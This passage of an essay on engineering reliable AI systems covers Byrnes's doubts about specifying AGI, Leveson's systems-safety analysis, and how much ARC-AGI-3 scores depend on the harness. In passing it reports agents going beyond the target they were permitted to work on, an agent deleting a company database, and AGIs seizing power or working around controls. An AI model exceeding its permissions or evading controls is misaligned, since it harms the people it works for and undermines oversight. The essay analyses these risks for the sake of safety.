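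5. They run a realistic full-scale test where they can, and expect the measurements to match the predictions.
6. They build it with meticulous checks of the product against the specification, and of the specification against what users really need.
7. They work in organisations where people care about getting things right when nobody is watching, and where someone analyses every near miss.

The third and fourth items show how far current AI testing falls short, even for modest systems. The factory's safety case rested on 3,000 tests without a failure. Byrnes's colleagues would have wanted a theory that predicts the error rate, for example from the length of the manual page and the number of similar parts on it, and tests of whether the rate changes as predicted. Nobody has such a theory for a language model. The twelve metrics describe an agent's past behavior and can't predict what it will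 do in untested situations.

Byrnes thinks the list fails at the first item for AGI. His example is an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have told Bezos how to run a cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist yet. Such an AI would be valuable because nobody could have written down what it should do. It would also make decisions too fast and on too large a scale for people to check.

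Byrnes still regards the older engineering practices on his list as the bare minimum for getting something right at the first attempt. The solar probe's sensor had to work the first time it reached the sun, and he expects that AGIs will have to make acceptable decisions the first time they have a chance to seize lasting power. A specification for an AGI would presumably have to cover its motives or character, and he says he doesn't know how to write or test one. He also doubts that the AI companies have the time, the culture or the wish to do such engineering.

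### Specifications that already exist

A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that AI laboratories do write long behaviour specifications for present systems. These cover how a model should respond to requests for a bioweapon or medical advice, and to questions about whether it is conscious, and they get longer as models become more capable. The commenter broadly agreed with Byrnes about AGI, but thought his view would seem strange to people who prefer current trends to abstract arguments about the future. Another commenter added that current models seem fairly easy to align with such specifications.

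This is the best evidence for Achiam's view, because it shows that part of what he asked for is possible and useful. But a written specification is only the first item on Byrnes's list. The laboratories train a model on examples and judgments that reflect the specification, then test whether the model follows it. They have no calculation showing that it will keep doing so in conditions unlike the tests.

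Byrnes argues against specifying only what an AGI must not do, such as break the law, because a capable system will find loopholes in any list that it follows to the letter. If it follows the spirit of the rules instead, a one-item list ("don't do bad things") would work as well as 300 pages, but nobody knows how to make an AI reliably follow either list.

His argument is weaker for systems with a limited set of actions. STRATUS has an undo for each command it permits, and ARGUS lets an agent choose its own method as long as certain conditions hold before a sensitive action. Both work without a full account of good behaviour because someone listed the actions in advance. An agent can still do damage through an action that isn't on the list, as happened with the request that deleted PocketOS's database.

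A third commenter proposed a narrower aim, such as making a single call to a model resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to a car that works perfectly on a warm, dry indoor track, which is little evidence of how it would handle icy rain at high speed. He distinguishes reliability, meaning doing a specific thing in a specific situation, from robustness when the situation changes. The prompt results give him some support, because some agents fail when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, and he has much larger changes in mind.

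Another commenter suggested that if 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre behaved well, engineers might be able to build a reliable system from unreliable parts, much as institutions do with people. As with voting, this depends on the AIs failing independently, which copies of one model are unlikely to do.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson doubts that reliable parts are the right aim. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system, and that accidents often come from interactions between parts that all work as their designers intended.

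One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in December 1999. The lander's legs unfolded during the descent, and the jolt made their sensors briefly signal a touchdown. Engineers knew that this could happen. The software was written to shut down the engines when it received a touchdown signal. The most probable explanation for the loss is that it stored the false signal and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and the software each worked as designed, but the requirements did not specify that the software should ignore signals from that part of the descent.

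The opposite case, a system that is unreliable but fails safely, is common on railways. In a standard train brake, air pressure in a pipe keeps the brakes off, and each vehicle carries a reserve of air that applies them when the pressure drops. If the hoses leak and the compressor often breaks down, the train will keep stopping and the passengers will be late, but a burst hose will stop the train rather than leave it without brakes.

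A compound AI system can fail even when none of its parts is faulty, as in the double payment to Bob. Higher scores on all twelve metrics would not have prevented that failure, because the problem was in the interaction between the agent and the bank. A system can also succeed with an unreliable part, as MAKER did when it completed a million moves with an error-prone model.

Leveson's method of analysis starts from the losses to avoid and works backwards to the actions that could cause them. It asks about four ways in which an action can be unsafe. For the factory assistant's instruction to open a pump, they would be:

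- **Missing:** the pump is leaking dangerously and the assistant never gives the instruction.
- **Wrong in the circumstances:** it gives the instruction for a pump that is still in use.
- **Badly timed:** it puts the instruction before the step that releases the pressure.
- **Ended too soon or continued too long:** the text stops before the step that refits the guard.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested applying this approach to AI because it requires a list of unwanted outcomes and the conditions that make them possible, rather than a specification of everything a system does. If lightning must not strike a device, for example, engineers have to keep the device indoors during thunderstorms. This makes the specification problem much smaller for the factory. It helps less with Byrnes's imaginary company founder, because some of the dangerous conditions would be unforeseen and the AI would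 have its own reasons to look for ways around the controls.

### The case for waiting for better models

This engineering costs money and adds delay, and some of it may soon be obsolete. A model that never made a mistake would need no retries or voting. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would automatically be consistent, and could be perfectly calibrated by always stating full confidence. Some weaknesses disappear when a new model arrives. On τ-bench, prompt robustness rose from 0.87 for GPT-5.2 to a perfect 1.00 for GPT-5.5, and this gain required no engineering around the model.

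OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* makes a stronger claim for the company's newest flagship model. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's product safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. If this result carries over to real work, a better model has removed a danger that would otherwise need gates and restricted credentials.

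However, OpenAI designed the test around one past incident and ran it on its own model. A result of zero also doesn't rule out a low true rate. Zero in 100 cases, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of 3%.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that perfect accuracy is far off on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making benchmarks harder as models improve. Meanwhile, two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how safely someone can use them. The GAIA results support this reply, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 improved accuracy but not reliability. But the evidence ends with models from May 2026, before Astra.

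### One model in two harnesses

A result from September 2026 shows how much a model's score can depend on its harness, the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

The Standard harness lets the model write notes for itself and carry them through the game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The better result was cheaper too, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds two further scores:

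| Model | Harness | Reasoning effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | not stated | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | maximum | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | none | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | high | 99.9% |

In the Standard harness, moving from Sol to the better model, Astra, added 55 points. Moving Astra to the other harness added another 37 and removed nearly all the remaining failures. Astra did far better in the other harness with its reasoning effort set to none than it did in the Standard harness with maximum effort.

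The July results for the older model were similar. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled the company's scores. In one game, Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's own harness, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first.

The second harness contains no special strategy for the games and only preserves the model's earlier reasoning, so supporters of better models can fairly say that it mostly removed an obstacle. But saving state between steps and deciding what to keep is ordinary harness engineering, and a mistake in it lowered the score of one of the strongest available models by more than a third.

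This also casts some doubt on the Princeton figures. Rabanser and colleagues used a single harness for each benchmark and ran OpenAI's models through the Chat Completions interface, whereas OpenAI built its improved harness on the Responses API. Some of the low consistency on GAIA may therefore be due to the harness, but nobody can tell how much until someone repeats the runs with a different one.

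High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are little evidence that a system will avoid most of the failures in the earlier cases, because in a puzzle game a wrong move harms nobody and no payment can go through twice. In Li's experiments, nearly all the models duplicated an action at the same rate when the network delivered a request twice. A better model can include an idempotency key in its requests, but this helps only if the service accepts one.

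People will also give better models harder work. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors per step and users give it jobs ten times as long, the p^N rule implies that about the same share of jobs will fail. Each failure may also affect ten times as much work. Rabanser and colleagues therefore want more autonomous agents to meet a higher standard of reliability. A person who reviews each suggestion from a coding assistant can catch its mistakes, but nobody is checking the work of an agent that runs unattended.

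The better harness also makes Astra's moves harder to investigate. ARC Prize describes the reasoning that this harness preserves as opaque, whereas the notes in the Standard harness are text that the model wrote. An investigator who wanted to know why Astra made a certain move could read the notes, but not the preserved reasoning that helped it win.
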